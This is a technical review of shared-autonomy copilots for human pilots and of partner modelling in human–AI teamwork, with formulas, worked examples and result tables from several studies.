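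Any list of goals omits something that somebody wants, and any set of human types omits somebody. A copilot that corrects the pilot's commands avoids this problem because those commands come from the real person with her real goal. Much of what makes a machine hard to control is also the same for every goal. For example, a spacecraft has to stay upright wherever it is going to land. The pilot also watches what happens after each command and can adjust at once, so a copilot that stays close to her commands doesn't need to know where she is heading.

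### A near-best action close to the command

Reddy and colleagues gave their copilot a simple rule: discard the bad actions, then execute whichever remaining action is closest to the pilot's command. The copilot learns Q(s, a, m), the total reward to expect from executing action *m* in scene *s* when the pilot has just commanded *a*. Subtracting the value of the worst action gives a score Q′ that starts at zero. An action is acceptable if

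Q′(s, a, m) ≥ (1 − κ) · Q′(s, a, m*),

where m* is the best action and κ, between 0 and 1, is the copilot's tolerance for poor commands. At κ = 1 every action is acceptable, so the pilot's command goes through unchanged. At κ = 0 the copilot always takes the action it rates best.

Suppose the craft in Lunar Lander is falling fast and drifting right, and the pilot fires the right thruster with the main engine off. This action scores 0. With the main engine on, the right thruster scores 5 and the left thruster scores 10. The other actions with the main engine off score below 4. With κ at 0.6, the copilot accepts any action that scores at least 4, so it keeps the pilot's right thruster and adds the main engine. With κ at 0, it fires the left thruster and the main engine instead.

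Because the command is an input to Q, the copilot can learn what the commands mean. The "sensor" pilot, which only fires a side thruster toward the landing site, got the most help at κ = 0, since its commands show the direction but are useless for flying. The laggy and noisy pilots did best near 0.5. Someone therefore has to choose a tolerance that suits the pilot. For a study with twelve people, Reddy and colleagues chose 0.6 based on the game's difficulty and an average player's skill, so the choice of tolerance relied on a simple model of the human.

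The copilot learns what the pilot's commands mean from a reward that partly depends on the hidden goal. It receives a large bonus when the craft lands at the right site, so in practice the pilot reports success or failure after each attempt. Reddy and colleagues first trained the copilot without a pilot, then fine-tuned it on each person's play. This method requires training time from each person instead of a model of that person, and a new task requires more training time.

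All twelve people landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with the copilot than without it. With its help, they also landed more often than the copilot did alone, because it couldn't see the flags, but they crashed more often than it did. Some found the copilot inconsistent and too quick to steady the craft when they wanted to descend.

In a second study, four people landed a real drone so that its camera faced an object that the researchers had picked at random and named only to the pilot. The tolerance was 1 when the pilot pressed a key and 0 when she did not, so she and the copilot took turns. The study did not test tolerances between 0 and 1.

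The simulations also support keeping goal inference. When Reddy and colleagues gave the copilot the possible landing sites and a roughly correct model of the laggy pilot, inferring the site by Bayes' rule led to much better assistance than using the raw commands. They recommend using such a model when one exists, so the case for raw commands is strongest when no good model is available.

### The smallest correction that prevents crashes

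Schaff and Walter's copilot adds a correction *m* to the pilot's command *a*, and the craft executes the sum. Training minimizes the average size of the correction, E‖m‖, while keeping the expected reward J above a threshold *d*. This reward covers only what every task requires, such as not crashing or flying out of bounds. A copilot trained for safety alone could cancel every command and hover, and the penalty on large corrections discourages that.

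A multiplier λ combines the two aims into one objective,

E‖m‖ + λ(d − J),

which the copilot minimises while a second update adjusts λ to maximise it. As long as J is below *d*, λ grows and safety counts for more. Once J exceeds *d*, λ shrinks and so do the corrections.

Sixteen people used this copilot, which was not tuned to any of them, and landed successfully in about 90% of attempts. They then used it to fly to a target in mid-air, a task it had not been trained for, and every participant succeeded significantly more often with it than without it. A copilot built around a list of landing sites would not have had this target on its list.

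The results with a simulated drone were weaker. Only seven of sixteen people reached the target significantly more often with the copilot, although eleven crashed significantly less often. Many said that the copilot steadied the drone by overriding their commands, which made them run out of time.

The objective doesn't include a goal, but it still depends on a human policy, because both averages, E‖m‖ and J, depend on the commands the copilot receives. A correction that is enough for a steady pilot may not be enough for an erratic one. Training took 100 million steps, so Schaff and Walter used simulated pilots. They cloned the behaviour of nine novices for Lunar Lander and fourteen for the drone, and switched between the clones at random, on average once every 1,000 steps, the length of the longest Lunar Lander episode.

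They also trained copilots with a laggy pilot and with a noisy one, then tested every pairing for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of Lunar Lander episodes that succeeded, then the percentage that ended in a crash.

| Copilot's training pilot | Laggy pilot flying | Noisy pilot flying | Imitation pilots flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 38.9 / 56.7 | 19.9 / 79.4 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
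| Laggy | 55.2 / 39.7 | 49.3 / 49.5 | 0.9 / 98.8 |
| Noisy | 82.8 / 7.3 | 86.6 / 3.6 | 14.7 / 48.1 |
| Imitation | 62.4 / 29.3 | 60.2 / 16.1 | 0.3 / 1.5 |

The laggy pilot performed best with the copilot trained with the noisy pilot, even better than with the copilot trained with the laggy pilot itself. Schaff and Walter suggest that the noisy pilot's random actions exposed the copilot to more situations. But the imitation pilots crashed almost half the time with that copilot, and only the copilot trained with them could prevent this. Training a copilot with all three kinds of pilot together made little difference, except that the imitation pilots crashed more.

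The imitation pilots almost never landed on the site, even with the copilot trained with them, but real people using the same copilot succeeded 90% of the time. The imitation pilots had apparently learned the novices' mistakes but not their sense of where to go. Real people could steer toward the site themselves once the craft was steady, which is good evidence that their commands convey their intent. Schaff and Walter tested people only with this copilot, so nobody knows whether the copilot trained with the noisy pilot would have helped them more.

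In the drone task, training the copilot with the wrong pilot did serious harm. The copilot trained with the laggy pilot cut that pilot's crashes from 23.4% to 0.8%, but also cut its successes from 67.6% to 6.0%. It prevented crashes by holding the drone steady against the pilot's commands. Schaff and Walter list the need for a human model as a limitation of their method. The residual copilot that Sha and colleagues built in 2026 still needs such a model, in its case a simulated pilot that replays recorded steering.

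### Adding noise to a command and removing it

In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a copilot without a simulated pilot or a reward, using only expert demonstrations with the goal removed from the data. The copilot uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to an expert's action, and the network learns to predict that noise from the scene and the noisy action.

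During flight, the copilot treats the pilot's command as an expert action that needs cleaning up. It first adds noise,

x = √w · a + √(1 − w) · ε,

where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and *w* falls from 1 towards 0 as the copilot applies more steps of noise. The network then removes the noise over the same number of steps. Each step moves *x* toward actions that experts take in that scene.

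The number of noise steps determines how much the copilot corrects the person's command. The command passes through unchanged if no noise is added. At the full amount, the noise erases the command, and the copilot produces an expert action for a goal drawn at random from the demonstrations.

Suppose experts push the joystick to −1 for the left cup and +1 for the right, the pilot pushes it to 0.6, and removing the noise moves the result to the nearer expert action. The noise carries her command over to the left cup's side 0.4% of the time with *w* at 0.95, 12% with *w* at 0.8, and 38% with *w* at 0.2. Light noise rarely changes her choice, but a few steps of noise removal can fix only small errors.

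Yoneda and colleagues found the same trade-off with a simulated pilot that always aimed for the left of two goals. Moderate noise helped it reach that goal more often, but near the maximum noise level its paths split evenly between left and right. In Lunar Lander, crashes fell steadily as the noise increased, while successes rose to a peak and then declined.

In Lunar Lander, seventeen people landed on the site in 1.8% of attempts alone and 32.4% with the copilot. Another fourteen used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts. They succeeded 89% of the time alone, and with the copilot they succeeded every time and took about a third fewer steps. Some of the gain in Lunar Lander did not depend on inferring the pilot's intent correctly, because the copilot landed on the site 27% of the time with a simulated pilot that gave no commands.

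Yoneda and colleagues also cite a bound on how far the executed action can stray from the command, which grows with the amount of noise. But the proof is for a different way of adding noise, and they apply it to their own copilot only as an intuition. Even a strict bound on each action would not limit where the arm ends up after two hundred actions.

The method needs no human model, but it assumes that the experts' actions cover whatever the pilot wants to do. The demonstrations therefore serve as a list of possible goals. They also act like a prior over those goals. If nine in ten demonstrations go to the left cup, the copilot will usually steer an ambiguous input to the left. If the demonstrations only ever place disks on posts, a pilot who wants to lay the disk on the table beside them will have to work against the copilot's corrections.

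A copilot may fail even when its demonstrations cover every goal. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, tested a diffusion copilot on a simulated arm with targets that could appear anywhere within reach. The demonstrations came from an expert reaching for targets all over that area. The expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone and none with the copilot, although the noise was only a fifth of the maximum. McMahan and colleagues suspect that the copilot could not work out the exact target from the commands. Pushes toward two targets a centimetre apart are harder to distinguish than pushes toward two cups.

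The command must also have the same form as the expert's action. According to *Assistron* (2026), this becomes a problem with large pretrained robot policies, whose actions can include quantities that the person's command does not specify. Filling in the missing quantities with random noise made the robot move erratically. Early diffusion copilots were also slow because they ran the network many times for each command. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a network that makes the correction in a single pass.

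### Stepping in only when it helps with every goal

A diffusion copilot alters every command, including good ones. McMahan and colleagues added a test that decides whether to use its suggestion at all. For each possible goal *g*, the test compares the suggestion *m* with the pilot's command *a*, using the values Q(s, ·; g) of an expert that knows the goal. It then averages the results over all the goals:

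A = average over *g* of sign[ Q(s, m; g) − Q(s, a; g) ].

The sign is +1 when the copilot's action is better for that goal and −1 when the pilot's is. If A equals 1, the copilot's action is better for every goal, and the copilot takes over for one step. Otherwise the system executes the pilot's command unchanged.

The copilot never has to decide which cup the pilot wants. If she is about to drive the gripper into the table, lifting it is better whichever cup she wants, so the copilot lifts it. If she pushes left and the copilot suggests right, her push is better for the left cup, so she keeps control.

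Eight beginners each played 90 episodes of Lunar Lander under each of three conditions. The table shows how the episodes ended, in percent.

| Condition | Landed on site | Landed elsewhere | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0 | 0.2 | 85.8 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion copilot always active | 68.2 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 13.8 |
| Copilot active only when better for every goal | 91.7 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 0.1 |

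The always-active copilot prevented the most crashes, but it often landed people in the wrong place or kept them from landing. With the test in place, participants crashed somewhat more but landed where they wanted and reported feeling more in control.

The test again requires a list of goals, but mistakes in the list have different consequences than in Bayesian inference. Adding goals can only make the copilot step in less often, so the only harm from a list that is too long is that the pilot gets less help. A missing goal is more dangerous. If the list omits pouring a drink away, the copilot may override the pilot when she tips the cup over the sink. When McMahan and colleagues replaced the real targets in the arm task with positions drawn at random, a noisy pilot hit 2.9 targets a minute, compared with 3.3 when the copilot knew the range of targets and 1.6 without help.

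McMahan and colleagues also proved two lower bounds on performance. Let ρ be the share of control that the copilot takes, *W* the gap between the largest and smallest possible reward in one step, and *D* the average difference between the pilot's and copilot's action probabilities. With γ as the discount on later rewards, the bounds are

J(shared) ≥ J(pilot) − ρ W D (γ/(1 − γ))²,

J(shared) ≥ J(copilot) − (1 − ρ) W D (γ/(1 − γ))².

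They conclude that shared control is no worse than the pilot alone when the pilot is nearly optimal, and no worse than the copilot alone when the pilot is very poor.

The first conclusion holds if the expert's values are correct and the pilot's goal is on the list of goals. When her action is the best one for her goal, no other action can be better for every goal on the list, so the copilot does not intervene and ρ is zero.

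The second conclusion is wrong, because it assumes that a very poor pilot triggers the copilot almost all the time. Suppose a pilot wants the cup on the right but confuses left with right, and steers perfectly to the cup on the left. Her pushes are ideal for someone who wants the left cup, so the copilot never steps in and she always fails. A copilot that ignored her and chose a cup at random would succeed half the time. The proof goes wrong where it assumes that when the copilot stays out, the pilot's action is at least as good for every goal, because the rule ensures this for only one goal.

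Between these extremes the bounds are too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, *D* = 0.5, and a copilot that takes 5% of the control, the first bound allows a loss of 245, even though the total reward can never exceed 100. At that γ, the same bound holds for a copilot that steps in equally often at the worst possible moments, because it measures how little a copilot can change by acting rarely. The evidence for the rule is the experiment with eight people.

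The rule also includes an implicit model of the human, because the expert's values are calculated as if an expert takes over from the next step. Suppose the quickest route to both cups is through a narrow gap between two bottles. For an expert, moving into the gap is better than going around, so the copilot may steer a shaky pilot into it and then hand back control. A copilot with a model of the pilot's skill would have let her go around.

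### Using earlier commands

All these copilots respond only to the current scene and command, so they correct a push to the left in the same way whether it comes from the pilot's goal, a slip or a habit. Reddy and colleagues wrote that inferring intent will in general require memory, although a copilot without memory had worked better in their experiments.

Wang and colleagues introduced Diffusion Sequence Copilots (DiSCo) in March 2026 to make use of earlier commands. According to their project page, *disco shared autonomy*, the copilot plans a sequence of actions that fits what the user has already done. It seeds the diffusion process with the user's actions and then uses inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model fills in the missing part of a picture to match the rest. Here the user's past actions are the known part and the coming actions are the missing part. The copilot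 carries out the start of the plan, then replans with newer commands.

When a pilot has been pushing steadily to the right, those inputs can keep one slip to the left from changing the plan. They can also delay the response when she changes her mind. DiSCo has settings that trade off expert-like motion, fidelity to the user's intent, and how responsive the controls feel. Wang and colleagues report large improvements in simulated driving and robot arm tasks. DiSCo relies on expert demonstrations, so it still treats a habit that no expert shares as something to correct.

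A copilot can't identify a person's task just by remembering a few seconds of their commands. Fu and colleagues object that correcting actions improves how the robot carries out each one, but can't identify the task or plan a series of steps. The same limits apply to newer systems that blend the pilot's commands with a pretrained robot policy. *SAPS* (2026), for instance, tests a version that sets the policy's share of control by how closely the direction of its motion matches the pilot's. Such a system can steady a hand that is carrying pasta to the pan, but it won't fill the pan with water beforehand unless the policy already has that instruction.

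### Widening what a person can reach

An assistant with its own body can help someone without correcting any commands, by clearing the way. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens. For a person in state *s*, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where *A* is a sequence of the person's actions, S′ is the state at the end of it, and *I* is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing the actions reveals about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. When outcomes are certain, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different end states the person can reach. Someone boxed in on all sides can reach one square and has 0 bits of empowerment. If a robot moves a block and she can then reach eight squares, she has 3 bits.

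The assistant's reward is the ordinary reward for the task, such as avoiding collisions, plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and another leads to a room she can reach through a third door. The robot gets no extra reward for opening all four, so it opens only the two that give her somewhere new to go.

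Du and colleagues compared the empowerment method with goal inference in a grid where a simulated person was trapped between four heavy blocks. When one of two candidate goals was correct, goal inference got the person to the goal every time, in an average of 2.6 steps. It succeeded 55% of the time when neither candidate was correct and 50% when every square was a candidate. The robot sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further evidence. The empowerment method succeeded every time but averaged 4.8 steps, because it opened up space in general instead of clearing the shortest path.

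Empowerment is too slow to compute for continuous motion, so Du and colleagues also approximated it by measuring how widely the end states of random action sequences spread out. This measure helped people land in Lunar Lander by making the craft more stable, but in the grid it occasionally led the robot to block the goal. Preserving a person's options can also conflict with their goal when reaching it leaves them with fewer options. A hovering craft can reach more places than a landed one, so a copilot that puts too much weight on empowerment would resist the landing.

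*AvE* measures what a person could do, but an assistant can also measure how much the person's actual choices matter. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) does this with learned representations of states and actions. For a future state *g*, its reward approximates

log [ p(g | s, m, a) / p(g | s, m) ],

which is high when the person's action *a* makes that future more likely than the assistant's action *m* alone would suggest. Suppose the chance that the person ends up holding the left cup is 0.5 before her push and 0.9 after it. The reward is then log 1.8, or 0.59. If the assistant was going to give her the left cup anyway, with a chance of 0.9 before and after, the reward is zero, so the assistant gains nothing by taking over.

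This method never infers what the person wants, but its algorithm takes the human policy as an input and learns from episodes in which that policy acts. For example, if the simulated person never tried a door, the assistant would have no reason to open it.

Empowerment can also harm people other than the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one user can disempower a bystander. The bystander's actions led to different futures without the assistant but all led to the same future with it. A robot that clears one person's corridor by pushing the boxes into the next corridor can disempower anyone standing there, and its reward does not include that person's loss.

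## Whether a distribution says more than one policy with memory

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant against a single human policy with memory and argued that such a policy could represent a mixed population. Researchers who train with partner populations instead draw a different policy for each episode. The two forms are mathematically equivalent for predicting what people will do and for finding the assistant that helps them most on average, as long as the single policy remembers the whole episode.

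Suppose pilots have to steer a robot arm past an obstacle several times in one episode. Half of them pass it on the left nine times in ten, and the other half pass it on the right nine times in ten. A memoryless average of the two groups always gives a left pass a probability of 0.5. A distribution over the two types predicts later passes better, because each pass is evidence about the pilot's type.

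| Left passes so far, with no right passes | Chance that the pilot is the left-passing type | Chance that the next pass is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

After one left pass, for example, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A single policy can make the same predictions without mentioning types. It only has to keep count. If *d* is the number of left passes so far minus the number of right passes, the policy goes left with probability

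(0.9 × 9ᵈ + 0.1) / (9ᵈ + 1),

which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 0.89 for *d* = 0, 1 and 2.

The memory affects how much a copilot can help. Suppose the copilot can start turning the arm before the pilot commits to a side, which saves 2 seconds if it picks the correct side and adds 4 if it doesn't. Turning early saves time on average only when the probability of picking the correct side is above two-thirds. With the memoryless average, the probability never gets that high. With either of the other models, the copilot can turn early after a single left pass, and it saves 0.92 seconds on average.

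### Why the two forms are equivalent

Let each type *i* have probability P(i) and its own policy π_i(a | s, θ), and suppose that a person keeps the same type for the whole episode. If the assistant follows policy σ, the probability of a particular goal and history is

P₀(s₀, θ) · ∏ₖ π_i(aₖ | sₖ, θ) · σ(mₖ | hₖ) · T(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ, mₖ).

Only the π_i factors depend on the type, because the assistant cannot see it and the physics does not change with it. Averaging those factors over the types, for the actions before step *t*, gives

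Wₜ = Σᵢ P(i) ∏ₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ π_i(aₖ | sₖ, θ).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of type *i* given the history is that type's term in this sum divided by Wₜ. The factors for the assistant and the physics cancel. Now define a single policy that averages the types' policies using these probabilities:

π̄(aₜ | hₜ, θ) = Σᵢ P(i | hₜ, θ) π_i(aₜ | sₜ, θ) = Wₜ₊₁ / Wₜ.

Over an episode of *n* steps, the single policy's action probabilities multiply to (W₁/W₀)(W₂/W₁)…(Wₙ/Wₙ₋₁). Everything cancels except Wₙ, since W₀ = 1. But Wₙ is also the factor that results from drawing a type at the start and keeping it. Every history therefore has the same probability under both models, whichever assistant the person works with. It follows that

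J(π̄, σ) = Σᵢ P(i) J(π_i, σ)

for every σ, so both models have the same best response. The proof still works if the types themselves have memory, like the laggy pilot in Lunar Lander.

In the obstacle example, drawing a type gives three left passes in a row a probability of ½(0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.365. The single policy with memory gives the same probability, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, while the memoryless average gives 0.125.

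In 1953, Harold Kuhn proved that two ways of randomising in a game are equivalent for players with perfect recall, who remember everything they have seen and done. A player with a mixed strategy chooses a complete plan at random before the game starts, while a player with a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each decision. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, gives the version that fits a population of people, in which the player draws one of several behavioural strategies at random and keeps it. If the player has perfect recall, there is a single behavioural strategy that reaches every point in the game with the same probability as this random draw, whatever the other players do.

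The result also explains what a clone learns from pooled recordings. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, averaged poker strategies by weighting each one by how likely its own choices were to lead to the present situation, which is the weighting in π̄. They pointed out that a network can learn this average by ordinary prediction if it trains on whole games, with each strategy played in the correct proportion. A clone with enough memory and data should therefore approach π̄ when trained on complete episodes from many people. This supports Laidlaw and colleagues' case for their recurrent clone, at least in principle.

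### Memory that is missing, wiped or unused

Without perfect recall, the equivalence fails. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) illustrates this with a player who chooses *a* or *b*, forgets the choice, and then chooses *c* or *d*. Suppose the player tosses a coin beforehand and follows either the plan "*a*, then *c*" or the plan "*b*, then *d*". Because the player forgets the first choice, a single rule can only pick *a* with some probability *p* and *c* with some probability *q*. It produces "*a*, then *d*" with probability p(1 − q). The coin toss never produces that sequence, so to match it, either *p* must be 0, which rules out "*a*, then *c*", or *q* must be 1, which rules out "*b*, then *d*".

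The same problem arises with a pilot who returns every day if the copilot's records are deleted each night. After a month of left passes, the single policy still gives a 0.5 chance that her first pass of the morning will be on the left. A distribution does no better if the copilot starts again from the original odds. The system has to keep either the full record or its belief about her type, which in this example is one number. With that number, the copilot starts the day with a 0.9 chance of a left pass, and turning the arm early on the first pass saves 1.4 seconds on average. If training draws a new partner for every episode, the assistant never has to carry this knowledge from one episode to the next.

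An assistant with memory may not learn to use it. In Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments with the Boltzmann policy distribution, remembering the person's past actions made little difference. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more striking failure in a version of Overcooked where each cook sees only nearby squares and wrong deliveries lose points. They trained two sequence models on recordings of programs learning to cook with 80 simulated partners. One model imitated the programs' actions as they improved, and the other predicted expert actions. Neither received a label for the partner's type.

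Jing and colleagues then paired the models with hand-written partners for 100 episodes each. Scores barely changed over those episodes, although each partner kept the same policy throughout. In one kitchen the models averaged −7.9 and −15.9, while a random helper scored 0.0. In another they averaged 5.5 and 9.1, against 0.2 for the random helper. The other four kitchens are weak tests of adaptation because the most capable partners earned at least 35 of the usual 40 points even with the random helper.

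Giving the imitating model a recurrent memory barely helped, raising scores from −7.9 to −6.5 and from 5.5 to 6.0. Letting the models see the past 2,000 steps instead of 250 did not consistently improve results. The hand-written partners behaved very differently from the training partners, which could explain some of the failure, but Jing and colleagues report that the failure persisted with new partners of the kind used in training.

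### The average pilot and the worst-served pilot

The equivalence concerns average reward. Suppose 90% of pilots are steady and 10% are shaky. One copilot earns a reward of 10 with steady pilots and 2 with shaky ones, for an average of 9.2. Another earns 8 with steady pilots and 7 with shaky ones, for an average of 7.9. A designer who cares about the average should choose the first, and one who cares about the worst-served group should choose the second.

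The single policy π̄ gives only the two averages, and a designer generally can't recover the groups from it. If each pilot passes the obstacle only once, a population in which half always go left and half always go right can't be distinguished from one in which everyone picks a side by tossing a fair coin. A designer who wants to protect the worst-served type therefore has to keep the types separate.

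Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train an assistant for this purpose. Instead of fixing the proportions of partners in advance, they let an adversary choose the weights β and look for the assistant policy that achieves

max_σ min_β Σᵢ β(i) J(π_i, σ).

During training, the assistant improves while the weights shift toward the partners it serves badly. With finitely many partners and a finite game of fixed length, taking the maximum and minimum in either order gives the same value. The proof uses Kuhn's equivalence in the other direction, rewriting the assistant's policy as a distribution over deterministic plans. The average reward is then linear in each side's probabilities, so the standard minimax theorem applies.

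The resulting assistant's average score is lowest when partners arrive in the worst-case proportions, so that score is a guaranteed minimum for any mixture of the same partners. In experiments that included a cooking task, Villin and colleagues found their method more robust than self-play, fictitious play or training against an even mixture of partners.

Even when the designer knows the worst-case weights, merging the types into a single policy can lead to a copilot that fails with some pilots. Suppose half the pilots always pass on the left and half always pass on the right, each passes once, and the copilot scores 1 if it has prepared for the correct side and 0 otherwise. Equal weights are the worst case here. Against the merged policy, a copilot that always prepares for the left averages 0.5, and so does one that tosses a coin, so training does not favour either. But the copilot that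 always prepares for the left scores 0 with the right-passing pilots, while the one that tosses a coin averages 0.5 with both types.

Training to maximise minimum reward may concentrate on partners who would score badly with any assistant, the problem Chaudhary and colleagues ran into. Villin and colleagues therefore also consider regret, measured against the best score any assistant could achieve with the same partner. They suggest minimum reward for cases such as surgery, where performance below some level is unacceptable, and regret for avoiding choices much worse than the best available. *ROTATE* (2025) also minimises worst-case regret, but only over competent partners, so it may neglect novices, as GOAT may.

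### Pilots outside the mix

A pilot who alternates between left and right fits neither type in the obstacle example. If she starts on the left, the distribution gives each switch to the right a probability of only 0.18 and each return to the left 0.5. The memoryless average gives 0.5 every time, so it predicts her better. The single policy with memory predicts her as poorly as the distribution does, because the two give the same probabilities after any history that some type could have produced.

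They differ in how easily a designer can repair them. With separate types, the designer can add one that alternates and give it some probability, without changing the others. A single network needs further training to learn the new pattern, and that training may also change its predictions for everyone else. If a person does something that every type rules out, Wₜ is zero and the formula for π̄ is undefined. A trained network will still output a prediction, but the equivalence doesn't constrain it.

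### Making the partner's type explicit

An explicit type is also easier to check. If the copilot displays "usually passes on the left", the pilot can correct it, which she can't do with a network's unlabelled internal state. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model names the partner's type, with a confidence level and a rationale, then selects a matching policy from a library. A network with memory can also produce such a label. In *RecBayes* (2025), a recurrent classifier identifies which of several known teams it has joined without ever seeing the teammates' actions or the full state of the environment.

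Two recent studies in Overcooked tested whether explicit types improve teamwork. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (November 2025), the types are the clusters of simulated partners that TALENTS learns. The table shows average scores with 12 unfamiliar simulated partners. All three assistants used the same population of 24 programs, which had learned to favour or avoid particular jobs, such as washing plates.

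| Kitchen | TALENTS | Assistant trained with Liang and colleagues' generator | Assistant trained directly with the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS clearly outperforms both alternatives only in the open kitchen. In the hallway it leads by about one and a half standard errors, and in the ring it roughly ties with the assistant trained directly. In a study with 119 people, however, it scored significantly higher than both.

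Assistants that modelled their partner did not always score well. In a further comparison, averaged over the kitchens, TALENTS scored 606 and E3T, which predicts what its partner will do, scored 549. PACE, which rewards an assistant for identifying its partner, scored 313, while the assistant trained directly with the population scored 344.

An experiment that varied the number of clusters comes closest to testing the labels. With one cluster, which makes the label useless, the assistant scored 651. With eleven, the number chosen by a standard measure of how well clusters separate, it scored 866. But it scored 620 with four clusters and 649 with sixteen, so adding clusters did not reliably help. Changing the number of clusters also changed the training partners, which the program generated from the clusters.

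The experiment also does not separate the effect of the label from the effect of memory. The TALENTS assistant sees only the present scene and the label, so the label is its only memory of what the partner did earlier. That memory is short. At the reported setting, the update spreads 40% of the belief evenly over all the clusters after each action. If the next five actions favour no cluster, less than 8% of a cluster's lead remains. This makes the label a poor way to remember a long-term habit, such as a pilot passing on the left all week.

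Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (May 2026), label the assistant's responses instead. In their method, IAD, a high-level policy chooses one of five or six "skills", and a low-level policy chooses actions to suit the skill *z*. To keep the skills from becoming identical, the low-level policy earns a bonus of

KL( π_low(· | s, z) ‖ Σ_z′ π_high(z′ | s) π_low(· | s, z′) ),

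which grows as the actions under one skill diverge from the average over all skills. Nothing in the bonus refers to the partner. A skill comes to match a kind of partner only if choosing it for that partner raises the team's score.

Ahmad and colleagues compared IAD with fictitious co-play and with HiPT, an earlier method that also chooses among skills. The table shows average scores with unfamiliar simulated partners and with 24 people, who played only with HiPT and IAD.

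| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play, simulated | HiPT, simulated | IAD, simulated | HiPT, people | IAD, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 138 | 118 | 173 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 91 | 86 | 141 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination ring | 84 | 96 | 115 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter circuit | 51 | 38 | 60 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced coordination | 37 | 36 | 44 | 20 | 35 |

IAD had the highest average in every case. Ahmad and colleagues put its improvement with people at 22% to 47%, but their averages imply 30% to 75%. They don't report how much scores varied between participants, so it is hard to judge how reliable the gains are.

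HiPT and IAD both have recurrent memory and choose a labelled skill, so the gap between them reflects IAD's bonus for distinct skills and its learned rule for when to switch, not the value of a label. Fictitious co-play uses no labels and still beat HiPT in four of the five kitchens with simulated partners, but Ahmad and colleagues don't say whether their version of it had memory.

To isolate the value of an explicit type, a study would have to compare two assistants with the same memory and training partners, and give the type label to only one assistant. Liang and colleagues came closer to this by giving their assistant an estimate of its partner's latent vector, but the estimate did not help in the long run.

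## Whether a few actions can separate goal from skill

A copilot has to infer both the pilot's goal and her skill from the same pushes, whereas in Overcooked the partner's goal of delivering soup is already given. If the pilot pushes toward cup A twice and then toward cup B, she may want B after all, or she may want A but have poor control.

Suppose an expert pushes toward the cup she wants with probability 0.9 and a novice does so with probability 0.6. Both kinds of pilot and both cups are equally likely at the start. The copilot calculates the probability of the pushes A, A, B under each combination of goal and skill.

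| | Wants A | Wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Novice | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 |

The four numbers add up to 0.330. The two for cup A add up to 0.225, so the belief in A is 0.225 / 0.330 = 0.68. The two for an expert add up to 0.090, so the chance that the pilot is an expert has fallen from 0.50 to 0.090 / 0.330 = 0.27. The next table compares this joint inference with copilots that assume a fixed level of skill.

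| Pushes | Belief in A, assuming an expert | Belief in A, assuming a novice | Belief in A, inferring both | Chance of an expert, inferring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A, A | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| A, A, A | 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| A, A, B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The copilot can learn about skill before it knows the goal. An expert's second push matches her first 82% of the time and a novice's only 52%, whichever cup they want. Inconsistency is therefore evidence of low skill, and it also weakens the evidence from earlier pushes. If a copilot assumed that everyone pushes toward their intended cup with the average probability of 0.75, it would assign goal A a probability of 0.75 after two pushes toward A and one toward B. Inferring goal and skill jointly gives 0.68, because the stray push makes it more likely that the first two came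 from a novice.

The difference can change what the arm should do. With the costs in the earlier two-cup example, the arm should commit to A only when its belief in A is above 0.833. A copilot that assumes the user is an expert would commit to A after seeing the actions A, A, B. Under the joint belief over goal and skill, the arm should take the middle path, because its expected cost is 5, compared with 5.9 for committing.

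Many systems still infer only the goal. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) follows what it calls the standard pipeline, in which Bayes' rule updates the probability of each goal and the gap in probability between the two most likely goals sets the robot's share of control. After the actions A, A, B, that gap would be 0.80 if the system assumes the user is an expert, 0.20 if it assumes a novice, and 0.36 if it infers goal and skill together.

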